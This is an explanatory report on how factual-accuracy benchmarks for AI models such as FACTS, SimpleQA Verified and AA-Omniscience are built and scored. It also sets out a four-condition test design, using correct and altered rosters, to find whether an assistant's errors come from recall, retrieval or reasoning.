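FACTS Parametric, the closed-book part, has 2,104 short questions, such as who played harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that reflect the interests of many users, favouring less popular topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, proposed an answer to each. The researchers kept a question only if a Wikipedia page supported the answer and none of five open models could answer it without search. Three people then checked each remaining question and answer.

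The Wikipedia rule makes failures easier to interpret. Developers almost certainly include Wikipedia in their training data, so a failure probably means that the model did not store or could not recall a fact that was in its training data.

Another rule keeps FACTS Parametric from testing whether a model's roster information is current. A question qualifies only if its answer never changes or if the question states the date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?" "Who is Denver's quarterback?" would not qualify, but "Who was Denver's starting quarterback at the beginning of the 2023 season?" could, and the right answer is Russell Wilson. A model whose information ends in 2023 would get that question right and could still treat Wilson as Denver's quarterback in a plan for January 2026.

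The rule that answers must not change over time exists because an answer key that changes every week takes a lot of work to maintain. Even with this rule, the key may not be fully stable. One published question is about the boxer Cristian Mijares's record and gives no date, so the listed answer of 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws will be wrong if he fights again.

#### Separating wrong answers from "I don't know"

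Accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, counts a wrong answer the same as an admission of ignorance, which rewards guessing. Many short-answer tests therefore record three outcomes. In *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a grading model marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the names of Barack Obama's children, a reply that offers two possible pairs without choosing counts as not attempted, while one that hedges but settles on a wrong name counts as incorrect.

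Their main score is F1, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions answered correctly. This gives some credit for declining to answer, but it can still hide a lot, as two of their results show.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Wrong | 16.3% | 69.1% |
| Not attempted | 64.5% | 3.1% |
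| F1 score | 28.3 | 28.2 |
| Right minus wrong | 2.9 | −41.3 |

By F1 the two models are practically equal, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, made errors count directly. They work at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Their test had 6,000 questions on 42 subjects in business, health, law, science, software and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the prompt told models to answer only if they were confident. With n questions, c right answers and i wrong ones, the three measures are:

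accuracy = c / n

hallucination rate = i / (n − c)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / n

The remaining responses either declined or were only partly correct, such as "25" when the exact answer was 24.8.

Grok 4 and GPT-5, both set to high reasoning, each had an accuracy of 39%, or about 2,340 correct answers. Of the remaining 3,660 or so questions, Grok 4 answered about 2,340 wrongly, a hallucination rate of 64%, and GPT-5 answered about 2,960 wrongly, a rate of 81%. Grok 4's index was therefore close to zero, while GPT-5's was about −10. Accuracy alone would not show that GPT-5 gave about 620 more wrong answers.

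The hallucination rate is the chance that a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not the chance that any given answer is wrong. A model that got 95% of the questions right and the other 5% wrong would therefore have a hallucination rate of 100%. The index has a different weakness, since a model that declined every question would score 0. That score would have ranked fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested, although none of them answered fewer than 42% of the questions.

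Results also depend on whether the prompt encourages guessing. The research group Epoch AI runs the same 1,000 questions as Haas and colleagues. According to its *SimpleQA Verified*, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them when it received only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, the group began telling models that "this is a guessing game, not a test", and refusals fell from an average of 15% to under 1%. The new scores compare knowledge more fairly, but they no longer measure whether a model declines questions it cannot answer.

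### Recall with search

Haas and colleagues report that models with tools such as web search answer almost all SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, so the benchmark is too easy as a test of searching. The 1,884 questions in FACTS Search are harder because most require several facts. For example, one asks which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first, so a model has to identify the creator, find the films and compare their dates.

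People wrote 328 of the questions, and software produced the other 1,556 from Wikipedia and Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of linked facts. The researchers discarded any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching. All models used the same search engine, Brave, so differences in their scores come from how they searched and used the results. An assistant connected to a different search engine might do better or worse.

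More searching did not lead to higher accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with an average of 3.39 searches per question, while Grok 4 Fast averaged 4.74 and got 67.3% of questions right. Some models made fewer errors by declining to answer more often. Claude 4.5 Opus declined 16.9% of the questions and got 88.2% of the rest right, slightly better than Gemini 3 Pro's 87.6%.

FACTS Search also excludes questions about current rosters, even though they would be a natural test of search. Three raters had to agree that each answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. Cheng and colleagues considered asking only about facts newer than a model's training data, so that the model would have to search, but rejected the idea because models have different cut-off dates. They acknowledge that FACTS does not cover fast-changing information.

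### Keeping to a supplied document

FACTS Grounding gives a model a document, a request and an instruction to use nothing but the document. It has 1,719 such tasks, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, or roughly 20,000 words, on medicine, law, technology, finance and retail. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) describes two checks, both carried out by language models acting as judges:

1. Does the response meet the request? If a user asks why a company's revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" fails, even though the document supports it.
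2. Does the document support every claim in the response? A single unsupported claim makes the whole response fail.

Without the check on usefulness, a model could raise its score by saying almost nothing. The check on support requires every claim to be supported, so a response with 20 independent claims, each 98% likely to be supported, would pass only 67% of the time. A score of about 70% therefore does not mean that 30% of a model's statements lack support.

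A response can also pass while being false about the world, if the document is out of date.

Language models tend to favour their own output when judging, so the original version averaged the verdicts of three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The 2025 version uses Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 as judges. The closed-book and search parts use only Gemini judges, and a Gemini model ranks first on both. For the closed-book part, Cheng and colleagues compared their single judge with a panel of models from Google, OpenAI and xAI and found the same ranking. A judge also has less room for favouritism when matching a short answer to a key than when assessing a page of prose.

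Artificial Analysis applies a similar all-or-nothing rule to legal work. In one test in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a model prepares legal documents from source files and scores zero on the task if its work contains a single material hallucination.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Many long answers do not come with a document to check them against. The usual method is to split the answer into single claims, find evidence for each and count how many the evidence supports. FActScore, a method from 2023, does this with reliable sources such as Wikipedia. Suppose an assistant wrote in January 2026 that "Russell Wilson, who came to Denver from Seattle in 2022, is the Broncos' starting quarterback." The sentence contains three claims:

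| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Wilson came to Denver in 2022 | Yes |
| He came from Seattle | Yes |
| He is Denver's starting quarterback in January 2026 | No |

The sentence scores 2/3. It would score zero under the stricter rule of FACTS Grounding. The stricter result is more useful to someone planning Denver's offense, because the plan depends entirely on the unsupported claim. The average is more informative for a biography, where the claims matter about equally.

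Splitting an answer into separate claims can also lose information. "He is the starting quarterback" cannot be checked on its own, so whoever splits the text has to add the player's name and the date. Without the date, a checker that finds an article from 2023 could mark the claim as supported even if it is no longer true.

*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) presents INTRA, a method that checks claims without searching for evidence, because searching for every claim is slow and irrelevant pages cause mistakes. INTRA passes a claim through an open model and reads the numbers that the model computes at each of its middle layers. For each layer, a small trained classifier estimates the probability that the claim is true, and a weighted sum of these estimates gives the final score. INTRA had the best average result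 among 18 methods on nine datasets.

INTRA could flag suspicious claims with little compute, but it uses only the information in the model's weights, so it would probably accept outdated claims. Some of the evidence for INTRA is also indirect, because the correctness labels in one dataset came from another language model.

### Questions that change with the world

Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *AntiLeakBench*, found a way to test changing facts without people rewriting the questions. They used Wikidata, a public database that volunteers update. It stores facts as triples such as (Lionel Messi, member of sports team, Inter Miami), often with start and end dates. Their software builds a test for a given model in four steps:

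1. Put each subject's entries for one relation, such as Messi's teams, in order of start date.
2. Find entries that began after the model's training cut-off and differ from the previous one. For a model trained before mid-2023, Messi's move from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami qualifies.
3. Find a version of the relevant Wikipedia article from after the change whose summary names both the player and the new team.
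4. Turn the entry into a question: "What sports team is Lionel Andrés Messi a member of?"

In the multiple-choice version, the options are the new team, the old team, "Unknown" and an unrelated answer taken from another question. Including the old team lets researchers count outdated answers separately from other errors. If a model trained in 2023 were asked for Russell Wilson's team in 2024, Pittsburgh would be the right answer and Denver the outdated one.

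The models received the Wikipedia article with the question, so the test measures whether they follow a current source when their weights may hold an older answer. Most did worse on facts from after their cut-off. As the facts became newer, Mistral-Nemo's share of correct choices fell from 91.0% to 85.5%, and its share of outdated choices rose from 6.4% to 13.3%. Some models began to do worse even before their official cut-off.

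The method has gaps that matter for rosters. It relies on finding a new entry, so it would miss a player who leaves a club without joining another, as Wilson did when he retired. The questions also give no date. Because a footballer can belong to a club and a national team at once, "Argentina" would be a true answer about Messi that does not match the answer key. The unrelated option can also be absurd, such as "Prime Minister of Romania" in the Messi example, which left only two teams to choose between.

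All 12 models in the study are now old, and each new model needs a fresh set of questions. Wu and colleagues criticised the news-quiz test RealTimeQA because it depended on human work and had hardly been updated. In more recent tests, Suzgun and colleagues had a language model write questions from each day's BBC articles in 2026, and Full Fact repeated the same questions every day to see whether the answers stayed current. News questions cover more kinds of change than Wikidata does, but neither of these recent tests offers the old answer as a separate option for every question.

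### Where the scores go wrong

#### The answer key

Haas and colleagues built SimpleQA Verified largely because the original SimpleQA had errors in its answer key and many near-duplicate questions. For example, 119 of its 4,326 questions asked when towns in Colombia were founded. At one stage, they removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions, about 12%, because the sources conflicted or the wording was ambiguous. They also corrected some answers and accepted numerical answers within a range. These changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 54.0 to 58.4, although the model had not changed.

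Some errors survived the clean-up. One of the paper's six sample questions asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, and gives the answer as 33.7738. The city's latitude is about 14 degrees south, and 33.77 is its longitude, so a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong. Automatically built answer keys have errors too. When people checked a sample of AntiLeakBench's simpler questions, 96.7% of the answers were right.

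#### The judge

Judges make far more mistakes on long responses than on short answers. Cheng and colleagues compared the FACTS Grounding judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published percentages imply that people considered 252 responses fully supported and 68 not. The last row of the table shows a hypothetical judge that approves everything.

| Judge | Supported responses approved (of 252) | Unsupported responses caught (of 68) | Accuracy |
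|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 33 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 46 | 71.6% |
| Approves everything | 252 | 0 | 78.8% |

A judge that approved every response would agree with people more often than either real judge, but it would never catch an error. The researchers therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to supported and unsupported responses.

These errors narrow the range of scores. If the two judges made mistakes at the same rates on every model's responses, a model would score about 78% if all its responses were fully supported and about 42% if every response contained an unsupported claim. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% may therefore be much closer to the maximum than it looks, and real differences between models may be larger than the differences in their scores. The error rates cannot be exactly the same for every model, since o4-mini scored only 29.3%, below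 that minimum. Judges may find its errors easier to spot, and the check on usefulness lowers scores further. The human ratings may also contain mistakes.

To find grading problems with short answers, Haas and colleagues had the judge grade each response ten times. They then read the cases where its grades disagreed most. The judge often graded approximate numbers and partial refusals inconsistently. Under the original instructions, an answer of 8,333 United Nations volunteers counted as wrong because the key was 8,282. The new key allows any number from 8,199 to 8,365.

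#### The choice of questions

Researchers often keep the questions that existing models get wrong, so that there is room for improvement. This makes benchmark scores a poor guide to accuracy in everyday use. In the last step of building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues used a set of leading models as a filter and removed the 73 questions that all of them had answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6. An assistant that scores 55% on such a test may be right far more often on the questions people actually ask.

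Filtering can also disadvantage the models used as the filter. SimpleQA Verified used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and two later Claude models scored at least 4 points lower. The newer Gemini models' scores hardly changed, so the effect does not always extend to other models from the same company. Cheng and colleagues tried to avoid the problem in FACTS Parametric by filtering only with open models, which do not appear in their main ranking.

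#### Tests in the training data

A model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during training, which would let it score well without knowing much else about the subject. Epoch AI suspects this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. A model with search may also find a published copy of the test while looking for an answer.

Benchmark developers usually keep some questions secret so that models cannot memorise them. Google DeepMind (2025) released 3,513 FACTS examples and left the rest with Kaggle, a Google-owned platform that runs the tests. A model that had memorised the public questions should do noticeably better on them than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis made this comparison for 86 models when it revised its test in October 2026. According to *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, scores were on average 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private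 ones, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.991. Memorisation therefore cannot explain much of the models' ranking.

### Scores in late 2026

The revised AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions, after the company removed those that had become too easy. In early December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting had the best accuracy, 79%, and the best net score, 67. A year earlier, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 36% accuracy and a net score of 4.8 on the original questions. Most models score lower on the new set than on the original, so the comparison probably understates the improvement.

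The net score is still the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable 5.2 must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. It declined or only partly answered about 9%. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to more than half.

Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. They answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly, since higher accuracy would have put their net scores in the top three. They evidently decline many questions that Fable 5.2 attempts. Whether they are a better choice than Fable 5.2 depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If each wrong answer lost three points instead of one, Fable 5.2's score would drop to about 43, and a model with a 4% hallucination rate would beat it with accuracy above about 49%.

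A low hallucination rate does not by itself indicate knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the third-lowest rate at 8%, most likely because it declines to answer nearly every question.

Progress on FACTS is harder to judge. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both the search part (85.56%) and the closed-book part (78.93%). Those scores are only about two points above Gemini 3 Pro's scores from December 2025, which each had a margin of error of nearly two points. Stronger models have appeared since March.

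## How can a test find the step at which an assistant fails?

A benchmark score shows how often a model fails, but usually not why. An assistant that builds a plan around Russell Wilson in January 2026 may have recalled an old roster, found an old page or misread a current one. A tester can tell these causes apart by asking the same questions several times and changing only the information the assistant receives.

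### The four conditions

Each question asks for a fact and for a conclusion that depends on it. One such question is "List the quarterbacks on the Denver Broncos' roster on 5 January 2026 with their ages. Which of them was the oldest?" The correct answer is Jarrett Stidham, who was 29. An assistant that still counts Wilson, who was 37, as a Bronco will name him instead. The conclusion needs one checkable answer, because grading an open-ended one, such as a full tactical plan, would require experts, who might disagree.

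The tester puts every question to the same assistant, in a new conversation each time, under four conditions:

| Condition | What the assistant receives |
|---|---|
| Closed-book | The question, with search off |
| Search | The question, with search on |
| Correct roster | The question and the official roster for that date, with search off |
| Altered roster | The question and a changed copy of that roster, with search off |

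In the altered copy, an invented player called Daniel Orrin, aged 41, might replace Bo Nix. You can then usually tell the source from the answer. "Orrin" comes from the document, "Stidham" from fairly recent memory and "Wilson" from outdated memory.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Closed-book result alone | What the assistant can recall |
| Search against closed-book | The net gain from search |
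| Correct roster against search | What the assistant loses by having to find the roster itself |
| Errors that remain with the correct roster | Reading and reasoning |
| Altered roster against correct roster | Whether the assistant uses the document or its memory |

The altered roster is necessary because an assistant can ignore the correct one and still answer "Stidham" from memory.

Grading the fact and the conclusion separately shows where an answer went wrong. If the list is right but the conclusion is wrong, the assistant reasoned badly from a correct list. If both are wrong, the bad list probably caused the bad conclusion. The conclusion can also be right by luck when the list is wrong, as when the list leaves out Nix but Stidham is still the oldest player on it.

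Before starting, the tester should save a dated copy of the official roster and use it as both the answer key and the supplied document. The tester should run all four conditions within a day or two, in mixed order, so that a roster move or a product update doesn't affect one condition more than another. Each question should state the date that the key covers.

### An illustrative result

Suppose a tester asks 200 such questions and the assistant reaches the correct conclusion on 60% of them closed-book, 80% with search and 90% when given the correct roster. Search raises accuracy by 20 percentage points. Retrieval failures account for another 10 points, the difference between searching and being given the correct roster. The remaining 10 points are errors in reading or reasoning.

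These figures are net changes. Search might have corrected 50 answers and made 10 correct ones wrong, for the same net gain of 20 points. The supplied roster is shorter and cleaner than most web pages, so some of the 10 points attributed to retrieval come from the difficulty of reading a cluttered page.

The separate grades divide up the errors that remain with the correct roster. In this invented case:

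| With the correct roster | Conclusion right | Conclusion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fact right | 179 | 17 |
| Fact wrong | 1 | 3 |

Of the 20 wrong conclusions, 17 followed a correct list, so a better document would not have helped with those.

The tester should also record whether the assistant searched. Suppose it searched for 150 of the 200 questions and reached the right conclusion on 135 of them, but on only 25 of the 50 it didn't search for. That makes 40 errors, 25 of them without a search. Suppose also that supplying the correct roster fixed 17 of those 25 errors but only 5 of the 15 that followed a search. Most of the errors due to retrieval would then come from not searching, and an instruction to search every time might prevent many of them.

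The assistant chose when to search, and it may have chosen differently for easy and hard questions, so the same figures don't show that searching raises accuracy from 50% to 90%. The fair comparison is between each group's results and the closed-book results on the same questions.

### Sampling error and paired comparison

A different set of 200 questions would give somewhat different percentages. For a share p of correct answers to n independent questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

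1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

At 80% and 200 questions, this is about 5.5 points either way. At 60% it is 6.8 points and at 90% it is 4.2.

If the tester had used a different 200 questions for each condition, the 10-point difference between search and the correct roster would have a margin of about 6.9 points. Using the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because a hard question is hard in both conditions and its difficulty largely cancels out. The figures from the example show how:

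| | Right with roster | Wrong with roster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with search | 158 | 2 | 160 |
| Wrong with search | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Only the 24 questions with different results in the two conditions matter for the difference. If b is the number that only the roster got right and c the number that only search got right, the difference is (b − c)/n and its margin is

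1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

With b = 22 and c = 2, the margin of error is about 4.6 points. A tester using different questions in each condition would need about 455 questions per condition to get the same margin.

The formulas assume independent questions, but errors about one roster often share a cause. The 200 questions should therefore cover many teams, and the tester should group questions by roster when calculating the margin.

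### Separating retrieval from reading

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) made a comparison similar to that between search and a supplied roster in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They asked models 50 questions that each required two to four facts from different news articles. In one condition, a program searched 609 articles and gave the model the ten passages most similar to the question. In the other, the model received every article that contained a needed fact, mixed with 20 irrelevant ones.

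| Model | Ten retrieved passages | All needed articles supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 44% | 78% |

The search program found at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions but found every needed fact for only 19%. A passage about one fact may not resemble the whole question, so the search can miss it. The same problem could affect a plan for Denver if the search finds the quarterback's name but misses the injury report that rules him out.

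The gap of 26 to 34 points overstates how much retrieval worsens a modern assistant's results. The program searched once, by similarity, whereas an assistant can rewrite its query and search again. One condition also required searching all 609 articles, while the other started from a small set known to contain the answer. In a second test, on questions about research papers, both conditions used the same 11 papers. All five models still did better when given the whole papers, but only by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that comparison had just 38 questions.

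Banerjee and colleagues also required models to cite the lines that supported each answer, and counted an answer as fully correct only if the citation was right too. When two lines were relevant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main one 64.6% of the time and the other one 21.4% of the time. A roster test can likewise require the assistant to cite the line that lists each player.

In *PRISM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide a benchmark of 9,448 items into sets for missing knowledge, wrong knowledge, faulty reasoning and failure to follow instructions. They argue that when one question mixes these demands, nobody can tell which of them caused a failure. Across 24 models, the ranking for wrong knowledge matched the ranking for reasoning much more closely than it matched the ranking for following instructions. But because PRISM uses different questions for each kind of failure, it can show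 that a model is weak at reasoning in general, but not that reasoning caused a particular bad answer about Denver. Asking the same question under several conditions comes closer to identifying the cause of a particular error.

### When a document contradicts the model's memory

To find the source of an answer, *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (2023) tested 13 models on 480 questions, once with the original documents and once with deliberately revised ones. On average, the models' responses kept to the revised documents 7.7% less well than to the originals. A response could also contain the right answer but leave out needed facts or add others from memory.

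Newer models usually follow a single document that contradicts them. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five models about 450 facts, mostly about creative works, such as who directed a film. He then repeated each question after a sentence that confidently stated a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the wrong answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. Without the sentence, the five models answered only 40–62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often replaced an answer that was already wrong.

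Claude and GPT-5.5 switched to a false answer less often when the conversation already contained their own answer. In that condition, Claude switched 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%. For the third of subjects with the most Wikipedia views, the rates were about 72% and 71%. Gemini's rate hardly changed. An assistant that has already placed a star like Wilson in Denver may therefore keep that answer even when given a correct roster, which is a good reason to start every condition in a new conversation.

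Instructions had a much larger effect. For 100 of the facts, Jeripity Venkata kept the false sentence the same but told the models either to use only the document or to rely on their own knowledge because the document might contain errors.

| Model | Followed it when told to use only the document | Followed it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 7.6% |
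| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 70.8% |

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) found that models followed instructions less reliably. They first established a model's own answer by asking the question in several wordings, then gave it a whole passage and a multiple-choice question. When told to rely on its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2 with a passage that matched its answer, 33.7 with a plausible passage that contradicted it and 71.8 with an implausible one. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible contradicting passage than with a matching one.

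The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Jeripity Venkata used one plain sentence, while some of Sun and colleagues' passages were absurd, such as one in which a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. A model that is less likely to repeat such a claim might still repeat a false but ordinary one. GPT-5.2's poor score with plausible passages is harder to reconcile with GPT-5.5's 6.1%. The difference may be partly because a persuasive passage misleads a model more easily than a bare sentence does, but the models and question formats also differed.

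#### Making and grading an altered roster

An altered roster has to be believable, or the test will measure how the assistant reacts to nonsense. A 41-year-old quarterback, for example, is unusual but possible. The changes also have to agree with one another. If Orrin replaces Nix in the list of players but a later note still calls Nix the starter, either name could have come from the document. *CRiT-QA* (2026) avoids this problem by keeping each question and replacing the whole chain of evidence behind its answer.

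Invented names help because a model cannot have learned them in training. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) makes two copies of a passage that differ only in the invented value of one fact. A tester could likewise prepare one roster with Orrin and another with a second invented player. An assistant that gives the right invented name for each roster must have got it from the document.

*That's Deprecated!* (2025), a study of code generation, sorts responses into those that match the model's memory, those that match the supplied text and others. The same three labels work for rosters. A simple program should do the matching where possible, because Sun and colleagues found that when a model is used as a judge, its own memory can bias its grades. Such a judge might mark the invented player "Orrin" wrong because the name doesn't match any player in its memory.

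#### When following the document is right

For example, a tampered roster might list Orrin as Denver's oldest quarterback. If a user asks, "According to the attached roster, who is the oldest quarterback?", the right answer is Orrin. The user may be planning for an imaginary league or testing the assistant's reading. If the user asks who Denver's oldest quarterback really was, the same answer is false and could mislead whoever relies on it. A good reply would point out that the roster conflicts with what the assistant knows, or check another source. The test should therefore use both wordings and grade them differently.

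An assistant that distrusts every document that contradicts its memory would also distrust accurate updates. For example, the genuine roster of January 2026 lists Nix and not Wilson, which contradicts the information in a model whose training data ends in 2023. The assistant has to accept corrections for a supplied roster to be useful, but this can also lead it to accept a false one.

Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, turn this into a calculation. Their benchmark, GRACE, asks the same question with four versions of a set of facts: correct, missing the needed fact, wrong, and containing both right and wrong versions. It also records the model's closed-book answer. The score, like the Omniscience Index, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, per 100 questions. If a share π of documents is right, a system that always handles documents in the same way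 has the expected score

S(π) = π × S(right documents) + (1 − π) × S(wrong documents).

On one model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, systems that followed the document or let the model choose whether to follow it scored 64 to 72 when the document was correct and −57 to −74 when it was wrong. Answering from memory, the model scored about −1 regardless of the document, because it was right on 43.4% of the questions and wrong on 44.6%. A system that scores 70 with correct documents and −65 with wrong ones would average 56.5 if 90% of the documents were correct, well above memory, but −11 if only 40% were correct, which is below memory. It would score the same as memory if about 47% of the documents were correct.

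An assistant reading official club rosters should therefore nearly always follow them, while one reading anonymous posts should be more careful. Merely allowing a model to use its own knowledge did little to protect it from wrong documents. Of the questions Qwen had answered correctly by itself, it still answered only 8.2% correctly after reading wrong facts. Pham Van and Tran did much better by having the model write down what it knew, estimating how reliable each note was, and letting the user state how often the documents are right. Their system scored 45.3 overall on Qwen, against 29.4 for the best alternative. It did not help when the model lacked the knowledge, and a user who misjudges how often the documents are right will benefit less.

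### Correct data and poor decisions

Even an assistant that reads every document correctly can reach bad conclusions. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five models a simulated bankroll and had them bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League football season. The models received match results from 1993 onwards, player statistics and line-ups from 2008 onwards, and real bookmakers' odds. After each day of matches, they got the latest results. They could write programs to analyse the data but had no internet access.

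Each model played the season five times, and all five models lost money on average. GPT-5.4 lost the least, at 7.9%, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 11.2% and Kimi K2.5 lost 89.6%. Only three of the 25 runs ended with a profit.

Some of the losses came from failing to carry out a sound plan. The Kelly criterion, after which the benchmark is named, sets the share of the bankroll to stake at

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r,

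where p is the chance of winning and r is the profit per pound staked. At even odds (r = 1) and a 55% chance, the stake is 10%. If the true chance is 50%, the right stake is nothing, so a small error in p leads to serious overbetting. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct program for this formula but never used it, and later accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match. In 22 of the 25 runs, the model had no general method for newly promoted teams, which had little recent data at that level.

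A model can lose money on KellyBench even if it read the data correctly, because the Premier League betting market is very hard to beat and the odds included a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%. Someone with no special insight would expect to lose about five pence per pound staked. A person with two years' experience of football modelling made 5.1%, but on only 39 bets, and that person's own model gave a 38% chance of losing money. The researchers' assessment of strategy is stronger evidence of poor decisions than the losses are. On a 52-point scale drawn up with betting experts, the best model earned 26.5% of the points and the experienced person earned 73.1%.

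KellyBench has something like the correct-roster condition but not the other three. Because nobody ran it with the line-ups removed or altered, it can't show how much the models relied on the data. The models may also have drawn on memory, since the season ended before their training cut-offs. GPT-5.4 recalled the score of one match in its reasoning, though it then bet according to its statistical model. The researchers saw no sign that models exploited such knowledge.

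*GM League Arena* (Zhou, Pan and Zhang, 2026) tested longer-term decisions by making 29 models general managers of simulated NBA teams for five seasons, alongside one manager that followed fixed rules. The teams, built from real players' ratings, began with comparable strength, and each manager received the same kinds of information about players, contracts and finances. The teams won between 35 and 47 games in the first season and between 8 and 76 in the fifth.

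Claude Opus 5.5 came first and won three of the five championships. The rule-based manager finished 14th, ahead of 16 models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 won 75 games in its third season but only 56 in its fifth, after players it tried to keep demanded salaries it could not afford.

Since the simulator supplied the rosters, these differences mostly reflect how the managers used information, not whether they could find it. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether Opus 5.5 knows who plays for a real team today. They also come from a single five-season run per model in each sport, with no confidence intervals, so luck could explain small differences in rank. The managers competed in one league, so each result also depended on the other 29.

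### Repeats and close variants

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested whether models could be right every time on tasks that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of an original question and three close variants with details such as names or layout changed. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times.

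The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. To count as reliable on a family of questions, a model had to answer each of the family's four questions correctly on four tries, for 16 correct answers in all. If a model was right on c of its six tries at a question, the chance that four tries drawn from those six were all correct is C(c, 4)/C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four from n. The family's score is the product of these chances across its four questions. The five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

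Small differences between assistants on single tries became large ones on whole families. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on whole families, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% and 63.0%.

Repeating each question shows whether a model with 97% single-try accuracy fails at random or always fails on the same questions. If each try independently had a 3% chance of failing, the model would get all 16 tries right 0.97¹⁶, or 61%, of the time. If it always failed on 3% of questions and never on the rest, and those questions were scattered at random among the families, it would get a whole family right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six tries, and half from questions that it failed only sometimes.

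The 86% is not an estimate of reliability on roster questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, the models had no search, and 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image. On the families without images, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97%.

Repeating questions also improves an estimate of average accuracy less than asking new ones. Suppose a tester can collect 800 answers per condition and the true accuracy is 80%. Asking 800 different questions once each gives a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points. Asking 200 questions four times each gives 5.1 points if results on the same question have a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), barely better than the 5.5 points from asking each of them once. The tester should therefore use most of the answers for different questions about many teams, and repeat and reword a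 smaller random subset to measure consistency. The tester should choose that subset before seeing any results, because repeating only the failures would miss the questions that the assistant got right by luck.
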